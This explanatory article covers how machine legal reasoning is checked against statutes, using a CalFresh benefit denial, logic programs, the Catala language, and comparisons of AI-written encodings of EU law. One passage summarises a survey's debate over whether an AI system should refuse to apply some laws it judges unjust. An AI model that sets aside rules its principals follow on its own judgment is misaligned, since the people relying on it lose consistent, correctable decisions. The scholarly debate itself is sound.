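# How machine legal reasoning can be checked against democratically made law

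## What does it mean to check a machine's legal conclusion against its source?

For decades, government agencies have used computers to apply the law. Tax authorities use software to calculate what each person owes, and welfare offices use it to determine which households qualify for help. Officials and lawyers now also use language models (the programs behind chatbots) to draft rulings and briefs. These systems produce legal conclusions, which are statements that the law, applied to one person's circumstances, has a certain result. The computer has no authority of its own to impose that result, so the person has to accept it only if a law passed by a legislature requires it.

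Checking a machine's legal conclusion against its source means establishing whether the law requires that conclusion. The source is a constitution, statute or regulation whose authority traces back to voters, read together with the court rulings that interpret it. The check usually takes more than looking up the law, because computers run instructions derived from statutes through several steps.

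### The chain of authority

The chain of authority is the sequence of official acts that gives a rule its legal force. The chain behind an American welfare benefit is long. The Constitution lets Congress spend money for the general welfare, Congress passes a statute, and a federal department issues regulations under it. A state legislature then adds its own act, a state agency writes guidance for the counties, and a programmer turns the guidance into code. The idea of such a chain is old in legal theory. As de Martim (2026) recounts in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, the jurist Hans Kelsen pictured a legal order as a staircase on which every norm takes its validity from the one above, and H. L. A. Hart separated ordinary rules from the rules about how to make, change and recognise them. For a machine, this means that a sentence counts as law only if an authorised body has adopted it, however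 often it appears in legal texts.

Each step from statute to program has to be more specific than the one before. A legislature can write "needy households" into a statute without defining it, but a program needs a number to compare with somebody's income. So at every step a person adds detail, usually with permission, and that detail may be wrong, late, or more than the law allowed.

### One man's food assistance

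In June 2020 San Diego County told a man who lived alone that it was ending his benefits under CalFresh, California's name for the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). He worked part-time for Target, and the county expected him to work 14 hours a week at $12 an hour, or $336 every two weeks. It multiplied that by 2.167 to get monthly earnings of $728.11. He also received $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks, or $1,950.30 a month, which brought his total to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. He appealed, and after a telephone hearing that September the state upheld the county's decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) reproduce the hearing decision in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* and used it to test software that checks official explanations.

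The hearing decision identifies $2,082 as 200% of the poverty level. The basic federal limit is lower, at 130% of the poverty line, according to *SNAP's "Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility" Supports Working Families, Older Adults* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research institute. For a one-person household in 2020, that limit was $1,354, which also appears in the decision. The two figures are consistent, since half of $2,082 is $1,041, and 130% of $1,041 is within a dollar of $1,354.

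The higher limit rests indirectly on section 5(a) of the federal Food and Nutrition Act, which provides for "categorical eligibility". Under this provision, a household that already qualifies for certain other aid can skip some of SNAP's own tests. According to the Food Research & Action Center, an advocacy group, states may also use non-cash benefits paid for by Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the federal welfare grant, and 43 states and the District of Columbia do (FRAC, 2026). California's non-cash benefit is a brochure about family planning. In *CalFresh Modified Categorical Eligibility*, a letter dated 22 August 2014, the California Department of Social Services told counties that a household is exempt from the 130% test if its gross income is no more than 200% of the poverty level and it receives the brochure or can read it online. The department attributed the change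 to Senate Bill 855, an act of 2014. Nourish California, an advocacy group, reported in *State Budget & the CalFresh Gross Income Test* (June 2014) that the change was expected to add 92,000 households in the first year.

The state code's section on categorical eligibility, reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, directs the department to set up the programme in accordance with the federal act. It gives no percentage or dollar figure, so someone looking for the limit in the code could easily miss it. The percentage is in the department's letter, and the dollar figures are in the department's annual notice. For the year in question that was notice I-54-19, of 21 August 2019, which followed the federal cost-of-living adjustments that the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2019) had issued in July.

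Strictly, $2,082 was the ceiling of an exemption. A household above it loses the exemption and is subject to the ordinary rules, which disqualify it because their limit is $1,354. The department's letter gives an example of this. That explains why the county's own calculation in the San Diego case lists the maximum as $1,354, while Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla enter $2,082 as the limit. The choice makes no difference for this man, since he was over both.

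The choice of limit would change the result for other people. If he had lost his job at Target and kept only the unemployment benefit, his $1,950.30 would have been over one limit and under the other. Under the higher limit, as a categorically eligible household of one, he would have kept at least the minimum benefit, then $16 a month. If he had been over 60, neither limit would have barred him, because households with an elderly or disabled member face no gross-income test. Nobody could work this out from the number alone. The notice he received, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla quote it, stated that "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one", without identifying the limit. The citations in the hearing decision don't help much either, because the same manual section and the same handbook section are cited for both amounts.

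The number also moves while the rule stays put. The 200% limit for one person was $1,915 in fiscal year 2014 and $2,082 in 2020, and Los Angeles County DPSS's *Maximum Gross Income Level* has since listed it at $2,610. (DPSS is the county's Department of Public Social Services.)

### Where this chain slipped

California's records show that the law's meaning was lost at several of the lower steps. The 200% limit took effect on 1 July 2014, but the counties' software kept correctly applying the old limit of 130%, and the department did not expect a fix until November. In the meantime, county staff had to rework by hand cases that the software had marked ineligible, and then review applications they had refused since July.

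In April 2015 the department issued a correction to its guidance, also titled *CalFresh Modified Categorical Eligibility* (2015). The original letter had told counties to recheck certain applications refused in June 2014, but the correction required those households to apply again. It also replaced a table of the income levels at which households must report a rise in earnings. Los Angeles County DPSS's *Modified Categorical Eligibility* (2020), a guide for county staff, dates the 200% rule to 1 July 2011, three years before the date in the state's letter. The earlier date is probably a mistake. It would not affect a new application in 2020, but anyone who used the guide to review a decision from 2012 would get the wrong answer.

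Changes to federal rules matter just as much. On 10 November 2026 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) proposed a rule that would limit categorical eligibility, including the broad version that California uses. The proposal is not in effect, and the public can comment until 10 December, according to Paluzzi (2026), in *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP*. The rule would cut off 6 million people, by the count in Kim (2026), in *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP*. California's statute allows the state programme only with federal authorisation, so a final rule could remove the legal basis of the 200% limit without any change to state law.

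### Four links

A legal conclusion depends on four things, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

The source has to be valid and in force. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited precedents a chatbot had invented. Developers responded by having models search a legal database before answering. De Martim argues that this mostly changed the kind of failure, because the documents are now real but the version may be out of date or the passage taken out of context. Under his test for validity, a norm is in force on a given date if a recognised legal act had brought it into force by then and no later act had ended, suspended or replaced it. Applying the test to a past date can be laborious, since a legislature that amends a statute usually enacts only the new wording, and someone has to apply the amendments in order to the original text.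 The result is point-in-time law, the law that applied to a case on the relevant date, including any transitional provisions. For the man in San Diego, it means the limits for October 2019 to September 2020.

Then someone has to read the rule correctly. De Martim's example is a line in the Brazilian constitution that mentions religious entities and temples. By itself the line only names a class of bodies. The article's opening words, several levels up, state the prohibition and who must obey it. The San Diego dispute was also about how to read a rule. The man accepted the county's figures but testified that someone had told him unemployment benefit would not count as income. The state manual lists unemployment compensation as unearned income, and he lost. Other words in the same rules are harder to apply. A county may count only income that a recipient "reasonably anticipates", and "reasonably"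 is an open-textured term, meaning that applying it to a case requires judgment.

The facts have to be right, and careful legal reasoning can't ensure that. The $900 came from a state payment report dated 11 June 2020, and the 14 hours a week were a forecast. The exemption also depends on whether the household received the brochure or could read it online, so Los Angeles County requires its staff to document in every case whether they granted the exemption. Lawyers separate the question of which norms apply from the question of what happened, and de Martim limits his proposals to the first.

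Last, the conclusion has to follow from the law and the facts. Computers are best at this step, though programmers can still make mistakes in it. The man's pay and benefit came to $1,236 every two weeks. Even with the right law and the right facts, software that compared that figure with a monthly limit without converting it would have found him under both $2,082 and $1,354 and kept him on the programme.

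### Why measure an AI system against law at all?

Most developers hold their AI systems to a different kind of standard. A company writes a document describing how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and trains the model to follow it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers and computer scientists, argues that law is a better starting point, mainly because of who makes the rules and how. Companies choose their principles largely out of public view and with little public input. They rarely offer anything like the comment period on the USDA's proposal before they rewrite a model's instructions. In a working democracy, people can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts test the rules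 against real disputes, so the rules grow more detailed over time. When a legislature amends a statute, the standard changes with it, whether or not any developer agrees.

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Law leaves much important conduct unregulated. Strict compliance can also do harm, which is why legal systems excuse some violations and why people admire some civil disobedience. Some laws have been monstrous, and Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system would refuse to carry out laws supporting slavery or genocide. They are less sure about a lawful tax that falls mostly on a minority too weak to fight it politically. Yet a system that picked which laws to follow would undermine the equal application of law, which was much of the reason for turning to law. The researchers suggest international human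 rights as one possible backstop but do not settle the question.

The argument is persuasive for a welfare office. A caseworker who decides on CalFresh already has to follow the CalFresh rules, and it would be strange to let software making the same decisions follow something else. But the case complicates the meaning of "law". Legislators voted on Senate Bill 855, while the texts closest to the code, the department's letter and the county's staff guide, were written by people nobody elected. Whether checking a machine against those texts makes its decisions more legitimate is disputed.

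### Three methods

The three main ways of doing the checking differ first of all in when they act.

To build a rule program, lawyers and programmers decide in advance what the provisions mean and write them as code that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Both the translation and the resulting program are called encoding. The simplest rule program is a formal decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer selects the next. A rule program can also leave an execution trace, a record of which rules it applied to which facts. In the San Diego case, a good trace would have shown which of the two limits the county applied and why.

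A norm check happens during the decision, after an agent has produced an answer with reasons but before the answer takes effect. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as search or code. A separate test compares the agent's reasoning or answer with stated legal norms, and the agency can hold back whatever fails. Some researchers call this normative validation. One version uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. Another leaves the norms in plain language and has a second model compare them with the agent's reasoning or answer.

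A retrospective audit checks whether decisions an agency has already made were lawful and correct. Auditors often do this by re-performance, which means deciding the same case again from the same facts and law and comparing the results. California's counties did much the same in 2014, when they reviewed the summer's refusals using the correct limit. The weakness of this method is delay. By the time of the review, some of the refused households had gone weeks without food assistance that the law already allowed them.

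## How does a rule program decide a case?

A rule program decides a case by applying its encoded rules to the facts. Exceptions are the hardest part to get right, because legislators tend to state a general rule and then qualify it in later sections, or even in other statutes.

### Decision trees

A formal decision tree for CalFresh's gross-income rules, for someone living alone in 2020, could start with whether the person is elderly or disabled. If so, no gross-income limit applies. Otherwise, the person passes if their monthly income is $1,354 or less. Someone with a higher income is exempt from that limit if they make $2,082 or less and received the family-planning brochure or could read it online. If not, the claim fails. The man in San Diego is neither elderly nor disabled, and his income of $2,678.41 is above both limits, so his claim fails.

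People can follow a tree like this on paper, and the path through it also serves as an explanation. But trees quickly become unwieldy. A rule that matters on several branches has to appear on each of them, so when the rule is amended, somebody has to find and change every copy.

### Logic programs

The best-known legal example of a logic program is described in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language built on formal logic. Every rule has the form "conclusion if conditions". In their first version of section 1(1), a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect, and if a parent was a British citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. Two more rules define a parent as a mother or a father.

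The computer works backwards to find out whether Peter is a citizen. It looks for rules whose conclusion is citizenship and tries to prove each of their conditions. If a condition has its own definition, it tries to prove that too, until only plain facts are left, such as Peter's place of birth, which the user supplies. Some conditions, such as "good character", are open-textured. The simplest way to handle these was to give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character".

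Getting the rules right took several attempts. Section 1(3) gives certain children a right to register if they are not already citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record the section under which each person became a citizen, and the date. Section 47 lets parents make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth, which affects who counts as the father, so Sergot and colleagues had to change "parent" to "parent on a given date" in every rule that used it.

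### When a fact is missing

Section 1(2) of the Act covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Such a child counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues encoded this with two "not" conditions. The child is a citizen if there is no proof that the child was born elsewhere or too early, and no proof that the parents failed to qualify.

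Prolog handles "not" by a method called negation as failure. To establish "not P", the computer tries to prove P, and if it fails, it takes "not P" as true. For an abandoned baby, this fits the Act quite well, since anyone who disputes the child's citizenship has to provide proof.

Treating whatever can't be proved as false works less well for a rule such as "the county refuses a household if its income is above $1,354 and it is not exempt". Suppose a household with an income of $1,800 received the brochure that makes it exempt, but the caseworker forgot to record this. The computer can't prove the exemption, so it treats the household as not exempt, and the county refuses the claim. The household now bears a burden of proof that comes from the programming language and that no legislator or official chose to impose.

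Kowalski, one of the original encoders, later pointed out in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) that programmers write only the "if" half of a definition, and that negation as failure adds the "only if" half whether or not anyone intended it. He proposed that programmers use negation as failure only for concepts whose list of grounds they have explicitly declared complete. Legislators sometimes make that declaration themselves. Section 37(4) of the Act, for example, rules out any Commonwealth citizenship except under the Act.

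According to a summary by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, the 1986 team thought the assumption acceptable because statutes often list every case. That reasoning fits the rules better than the facts, because the law may list every ground for an exemption while a case file lacks the document that proves one applies.

### Defaults and exceptions

Exceptions cause a different difficulty. Two subsections of section 40 of the Nationality Act allow the Secretary of State to take away a person's citizenship in certain situations. A later subsection forbids this unless the Secretary of State is satisfied that the person's continued citizenship is not conducive to the public good. Kowalski showed how to encode the restriction by adding it as a condition to both earlier rules. The program then gives the right results, but its code no longer follows the order of the Act, and each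 new exception requires rewriting existing rules. He accepted that stating the exception separately was more natural.

Tax law is full of the same pattern. Under section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, people who sell their main home can leave the profit out of their taxable income. The next subsection caps the amount at $250,000. The paragraph after that raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another denies the benefit to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. Someone who read only the first subsection would get many cases wrong.

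In default logic, a general rule supplies a conclusion that stands unless an exception applies. A new fact can therefore cancel a conclusion that already follows, which is impossible in ordinary logic. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) presented a programming language with default logic at its core, which they designed with the help of lawyers. Programmers copy the statute into the file and write the code for each paragraph directly beneath it, so each exception appears in the same place in the code as in the law.

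At the heart of Catala is the default term, which has this shape:

`⟨ exception 1, …, exception n | condition : result ⟩`

The part after the bar is the general rule. Each exception is also a default term, so it can have its own exceptions. There are four possible outcomes.

| Exceptions that apply | Condition of the general rule | Outcome | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Irrelevant | The exception's result | The special rule displaces the general one |
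| Two or more | Irrelevant | Conflict, and the program stops | Two special rules compete, and nothing ranks them |
| None | True | The general rule's result | The ordinary case |
| None | False | Empty | This provision does not cover the case |

Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate a conflict with a made-up income tax. The rate is 20%, but households earning $10,000 or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%:

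`⟨ income ≤ $10,000 : 10%, children ≥ 3 : 15% | true : 20% ⟩`

A family with $8,000 and three children meets both exceptions. In most programming languages, the program would apply whichever rule the programmer wrote first, and nobody would notice the conflict. A Catala program stops instead. Merigoux and colleagues treat every conflict as a sign that either the programmer made a mistake or the law has a flaw. A lawyer then has to choose a rate, perhaps the one that favours the taxpayer, and the programmer ranks that exception above the other.

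An empty outcome is often harmless, because it may only mean that an exception doesn't apply and the general rule takes over. If no rule supplies a value, a yes-or-no conclusion falls back to "no", which Merigoux and colleagues regard as the law's own convention. Amounts of money have no such fallback, so the program stops, and the programmer has found a case that the rules don't cover. The program also stops if it needs an input that nobody has entered. In Catala, a blank entry for the brochure would therefore stop the calculation rather than defeat the claim.

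### The San Diego case as a program

The gross-income rules for a person living alone fit into one default term:

`⟨ elderly or disabled : not barred, income ≤ $2,082 and brochure : not barred | income > $1,354 : barred ⟩`

The general limit and the exception for elderly or disabled people both come from a federal regulation, 7 CFR 273.9(a). With a citation attached to each rule, the execution trace for the man in San Diego would look like this.

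| Step | Finding | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly gross income | $728.11 in pay plus $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit makes $2,678.41 | State manual, which lists unemployment compensation as income |
| Exception for elderly or disabled people | Does not apply | 7 CFR 273.9(a) |
| Exception for categorical eligibility | Does not apply, because $2,678.41 is above $2,082 | Food and Nutrition Act, section 5(a); state letter of 22 August 2014; notice I-54-19 |
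| General rule | Applies, because $2,678.41 is above $1,354, so the man is barred | 7 CFR 273.9(a); notice I-54-19 |

The notice he received mentioned one limit without identifying it. Here both limits appear in the order they matter, and he could have checked each against its source. He could also have seen that the result would change if his unemployment benefit were his only income and he had the brochure, because the exception for categorical eligibility would then apply and the program would never reach the general rule.

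This encoding has a bug. If a 70-year-old with $1,500 a month has received the brochure, both exceptions apply and the program stops with a conflict. Both exceptions give the result "not barred", but Catala counts any two simultaneous exceptions as a conflict. Under the law, a person can be exempt for two reasons at once. The programmer could join the two exceptions with an "or", or rank one above the other. Ranking them determines which reason the program records, which may matter later in the calculation because categorical eligibility can also lift other tests.

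### Covering every case

A programmer could easily miss that 70-year-old. With *n* yes-or-no conditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers. The CalFresh term has four conditions (elderly or disabled, brochure, income up to $2,082, income up to $1,354), which makes 16 combinations. Four of those are impossible, because no income is both below the lower limit and above the higher one. A person could check the remaining 12 by hand in a few minutes, but twenty conditions would give more than a million combinations.

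CUTECat, the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala, generates the cases automatically. It runs the program on one set of facts and records every condition that affected the result. Then it reverses the last of these conditions and has a solver look for facts that satisfy the new combination. If such facts exist, CUTECat runs the program on them and repeats these steps until no path through the program is left to try. For the made-up tax, it starts with no income and no children, where the 10% rate applies. Next it tries no income and three children, which produces the conflict. The last two cases both have an income of $10,000.01, and the tax is $2,000 with two children and $1,500 with three.

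Real statutes are much bigger. Merigoux's encoding of French housing benefits contains 251 default terms, and if each could independently go two ways, there would be more than 10⁷⁵ combinations. Most of them can't occur or make no difference. For the rental part of the law, CUTECat finished in 6 hours and 37 minutes with 186,390 test cases. It found one real conflict, which concerns people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. One rule covers shared flats, another covers single rooms, and neither takes priority. Merigoux had already noticed this by hand and asked the French administration about it, but officials thought the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation.

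Goutagny and colleagues also planted errors in 20 copies of the program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions, and CUTECat found all 20. All of these errors make the program stop. If a programmer had typed $2,028 for $2,082, the program would still run but give some people the wrong answer, so a lawyer still has to compare results with the statute. The tool uses round amounts of money where it can to make that comparison easier. It only partly handles dates and lists, so it may miss cases that depend on them. It also generates some impossible households, such as families who live in an overseas territory but are placed in a housing zone that includes none.

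### Rule programs in French administration

France has calculated income tax with a rule program for decades. The tax authority, the DGFiP, writes the rules in M, a language it designed in 1990, and the 2018 rules had 92,000 lines. Over the years, staff also added 35,000 lines in the general-purpose language C to handle calculations M could not express. The authority published most of the M rules but withheld the C code for security reasons, so outsiders could not reproduce anyone's tax bill.

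*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes a replacement called Mlang, which translates the rules into modern code and makes the secret part unnecessary. The researchers took over a year to work out exactly how M behaves. One puzzle was how it handles blank boxes on the tax form. Adding a blank to a number leaves the number unchanged, but multiplying by a blank gives another blank. Anyone who reimplemented the tax from the statute alone would be unlikely to guess this, and could get different answers for people who left a box empty.

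Lawyers at the authority write test cases by hand every year. Merigoux and colleagues could use 476 of them, and Mlang gave the expected result on every one. But these cases cover a fairly narrow range of households, so the researchers generated more. They made 1,267 by randomly altering the existing ones, and Mlang matched the old system on all of them. They also searched for inputs that run unused parts of the code. This produced about 30,000 cases, which they cut to 275, and these exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

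Lawyers wrote the 476 cases, so a match on one of them is some evidence that the program follows the law. A match on a generated case is evidence only that the new program agrees with the old one, and both could be wrong. The researchers never received the tests for tax that the authority recalculates after an audit.

By the time they published, the authority had approved the switch, and they expected Mlang to process every French tax return within a few years. They suggested next developing a successor to M with better tools for translating the tax law. Catala appeared the following year. In an early trial, Merigoux and colleagues used it to encode French family benefits and found a bug in the official software.

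### Why not let a model read the statute?

Encoding a statute takes lawyers and programmers a lot of work, but a language model can read the same statute in seconds. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, argue that models still can't be trusted with nested exceptions. All three work at Aethis, which makes the rule engine in their comparison, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The engine uses a solver to apply the encoded rules. They wrote 225 scenarios in four areas: two requirements of British nationality law, an invented statute on spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance policy.

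The spacecraft statute requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. If A stands for meeting the basic requirement, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission and D for having 1,000 hours, a candidate qualifies on this point when

`A or (B and not C) or D`

is true. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that candidate every time. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. When the researchers ran the other seven ten times each, it gave no correct answer in 70 attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped. All seven errors were refusals of people who qualified. A more detailed prompt, which told the model to consider each exemption separately, cut the wrongful refusals to four but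 produced 20 wrongful approvals.

In April the researchers repeated the test with the same prompt and model name, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68. Over the same weeks Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues plausibly attribute the changed scores to unannounced changes by the provider, but their own test software has also caused problems. They corrected one earlier score from 27% to 64% because the software had cut off some answers, and they withdrew another result they could not reproduce.

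The evidence that models are less accurate than the engine is weak. The engine scored 100%, but the answer key was its own set of encoded rules, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The leading models also scored 100% on the two sets of scenarios from real nationality law. The failures came from the invented texts, and the researchers wrote 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing what models got wrong. Stronger models did better even there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all 68 right in March, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in April. On 20 new and harder insurance scenarios, the leading models got between 18 and 20 right. The tests of models end in April 2026. If later models continued the trend, accuracy on short rules like these is no longer much of a reason to prefer an engine.

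Stability is a better reason to use a rule program. An agency can test the program on thousands of cases and rely on the results until somebody edits the rules. If it uses a model through a provider, the model may change after the agency tests it, and the results may no longer apply. The agency could avoid that by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, but it would still have no list of paths to test and no execution trace to show which condition decided a case.

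The engine also depends on someone entering the facts correctly. Simpson and colleagues tested it on 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, which gives the facts in ordinary prose. A language model read the facts and the engine applied the rules. Together they got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. Aethis also uses a language model to write the rules, and tests them on cases from legal experts before anyone relies on them. If the model misreads the statute and the tests don't reveal it, the engine will repeat the mistake in every case it affects.

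## How can anyone tell whether the code says what the statute says?

An execution trace proves that an answer follows from the encoding. It proves nothing about whether the encoding follows from the law.

No software can compare a statute directly with a program, because the statute is in ordinary language and somebody has to interpret it first. So researchers compare the program with something else, such as another person's encoding, a set of cases with known answers, or records of what happened to real people and companies. How much such a test proves depends on where the other encoding, answers or records came from.

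### Three encodings of the same Act

In late 2020 a group of Australian researchers asked three legally trained assistants to encode the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act without talking to each other. The sections allow "fair dealing" with a work for purposes such as study, criticism or satire. Although the assistants had already worked together on encoding legislation, pairs of their versions shared an average of only 4% of their basic terms, and no rules. The following week the assistants spent two hours agreeing on a list of terms, then separately encoded three other sections. The overlap in terms rose to 58%, but the overlap in rules was only 1%.

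Much of this was a matter of form. When the researchers tidied the names and tenses, the share of rules in common rose to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second. Their measure also compares the text of the rules, so it treats "if A or B, then C" as different from the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", which always give the same result.

Other differences did affect the meaning. Section 40 lists matters that a decision-maker must consider, and one assistant encoded them as ordinary facts instead of obligations. Another merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. Three people are too few to show how often lawyers disagree. The overlap figures also don't measure how often the three programs would decide a case differently, which would require comparing their answers.

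### Finding the cases where two programs disagree

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, developed a way to do this. They explain it with an invented rule about personal data. An organisation may keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if

- the retention period has expired;
- the person has requested erasure.

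The rule deliberately leaves open whether one of these is enough or both are necessary. If *b* stands for a legal basis, *p* for an expired period and *e* for an erasure request, there are two ways to encode "may keep the data":

`A: b and not (p or e)`

`B: b and not (p and e)`

Without a legal basis, both programs answer no. With one, they give these answers:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | Program A | Program B |
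|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |
| No | No | Keep | Keep |

A solver can find the two middle rows without building the table. It takes the statement "A and B give different answers" and looks for facts that make it true, such as a legal basis, an expired period and no request. Then it drops any fact that isn't needed to force the disagreement. This example needs all three, but in a longer rule many facts are irrelevant. The solver adds the remaining combination to a list, excludes it and searches again. Once it can find no more, the list covers every possible disagreement. If the list is empty, the programs are equivalent, meaning they give the same answer in every case.

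Most people would struggle to read such a list, so a language model turns selected entries into short stories. In one, a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient never asked for them to be erased. A lawyer who knows no formal logic can say whether the hospital may keep the records.

Real encodings rarely use the same variables. One might treat an erasure request as a single fact while another separates the ways of making one. Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 match the concepts across encodings, then compared each pair at the most detailed level the two had in common, which leaves out any finer detail. They could not measure whether the matches were correct, and when they checked by hand, they found some concepts they thought the model should have matched.

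In the experiment, nine language models each encoded ten provisions of EU law, which gave 360 pairs of encodings. In some pairs, the comparison covered less than 40% of the two encodings, and 89% of those pairs came out as equivalent simply because so little was compared. Vernie and Grabmair excluded all the pairs below 40%. About half of the remaining 304 pairs were equivalent, and the others differed on between one and 58,283 combinations of facts.

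The correlation between how much structure two encodings shared and how many disagreements the solver found between them was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship. A reviewer who compares two encodings and finds the same concepts in the same places therefore learns little about whether they would decide cases alike.

### A four-four split on the AI Act

One of the ten provisions was Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions and certain other characteristics. It then exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

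The solver found a case that splits the models evenly. A company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, the system is illegal. Under those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5, it is legal. The second group treated law enforcement as an exception of its own, while the first also required lawfully acquired data. (The ninth model's encoding had no corresponding branch.)

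Lawyers also disagree about this sentence. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading. The models saw only the article's text, not the guidelines or the Act's recitals, so missing context may explain some of the split between them. Still, any agency that used just one of these encodings would have settled a disputed question about racial profiling by its choice of model, probably without noticing.

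### Errors that every encoding shares

The solver looks only for cases where two programs give different answers. If both contain the same mistake, they give the same wrong answer and the solver doesn't list the case.

The EU directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers from certain terms that they did not individually negotiate. In one test case, during a sign-up meeting, a gym manager makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer has no chance to change it, and the gym can't prove that the two sides negotiated. The encodings of the directive by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 classify the clause as unfair. Kimi K2.5's does not, because it requires both that the gym wrote the clause in advance and that it failed to prove negotiation. Kimi's encoding is wrong because it turns the rule about proof, which is meant to protect the consumer, into an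 extra condition for finding the clause unfair.

But GLM's encoding is also wrong, even though it gave the right answer. Like Kimi's, it counts a term as not individually negotiated only if the term was drafted in advance. Under the directive, drafting in advance is one situation in which a term always counts as not individually negotiated, but there can be others. Comparing the two encodings could not reveal this shared error, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed it only by checking the Commission's guidance.

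Adding more models would help only if at least one of them avoided the mistake. Suppose nine models encoded the CalFresh income test from the basic federal limit, without California's letter about the 200% exemption. All nine programs would bar a person with an income of $1,950.30 a month, and the solver would find no differences between them.

### Review by agents and by people

A developer can ask reviewers to check each encoding against the law instead of comparing encodings with each other. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) did this for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. An AI agent wrote a short scenario, extracted the facts and encoded the relevant article. Four other agents then scored the work from 0 to 100 on whether the scenario was realistic, the code was well formed,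 the answer followed from the rules, and the rules were legally correct. The first agent revised its work until the average score passed 70.

Averaging the scores doesn't reliably catch legal errors. A sample that got zero for legal correctness would still pass if its three other scores were 95.

400 samples passed. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning picked out 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad. A legal expert reviewed their work. Because they chose samples that seemed clear, the results can't give an error rate for all 400. Each person judged different samples, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.

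In one failed scenario, a German manufacturer hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for occupational medicine. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the underlying details, including anxiety scores and medication use. The agents encoded the whole programme as a single activity, so the health provider's permission covered the personnel department too, and the code concluded that the employer could lawfully use the data. The code ran correctly and its logic was consistent, but it had no variable for who was using the data, and the four reviewing agents did not catch the mistake.

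Other errors resemble Kimi's. The GDPR gives people a right to receive a copy of their data in a reusable format, but one encoding counted the data as theirs only if their identity had been verified, which turns a procedural step into part of the right. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports similar trouble with the GDPR's article on lawful processing, where a model's simplifications and additions changed the scope of key terms. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents did best when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions, and worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that someone can breach by doing nothing.

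### Testing against tax returns

Programmers usually test software on cases with known answers. When such tests are used to check an encoding, someone other than the encoder should supply the answers.

Early attempts to have language models write such programs gave mixed results. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, by Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman, describes experiments that a Georgetown University team ran between June 2024 and February 2025. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven states' rules for SNAP and for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In a briefing on the project, the Digital Benefits Network (2025), one of the Georgetown groups involved, reported that the code was inconsistent in quality when the model wrote it straight from the policy text. More detailed prompts helped. GPT-4o was unreliable on state-specific rules when it worked from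 memory. It did better when given the policy documents, but it still sometimes confused recent policies with older ones that remained in force. The documents were part of the problem, since some of California's were scans that software could not search.

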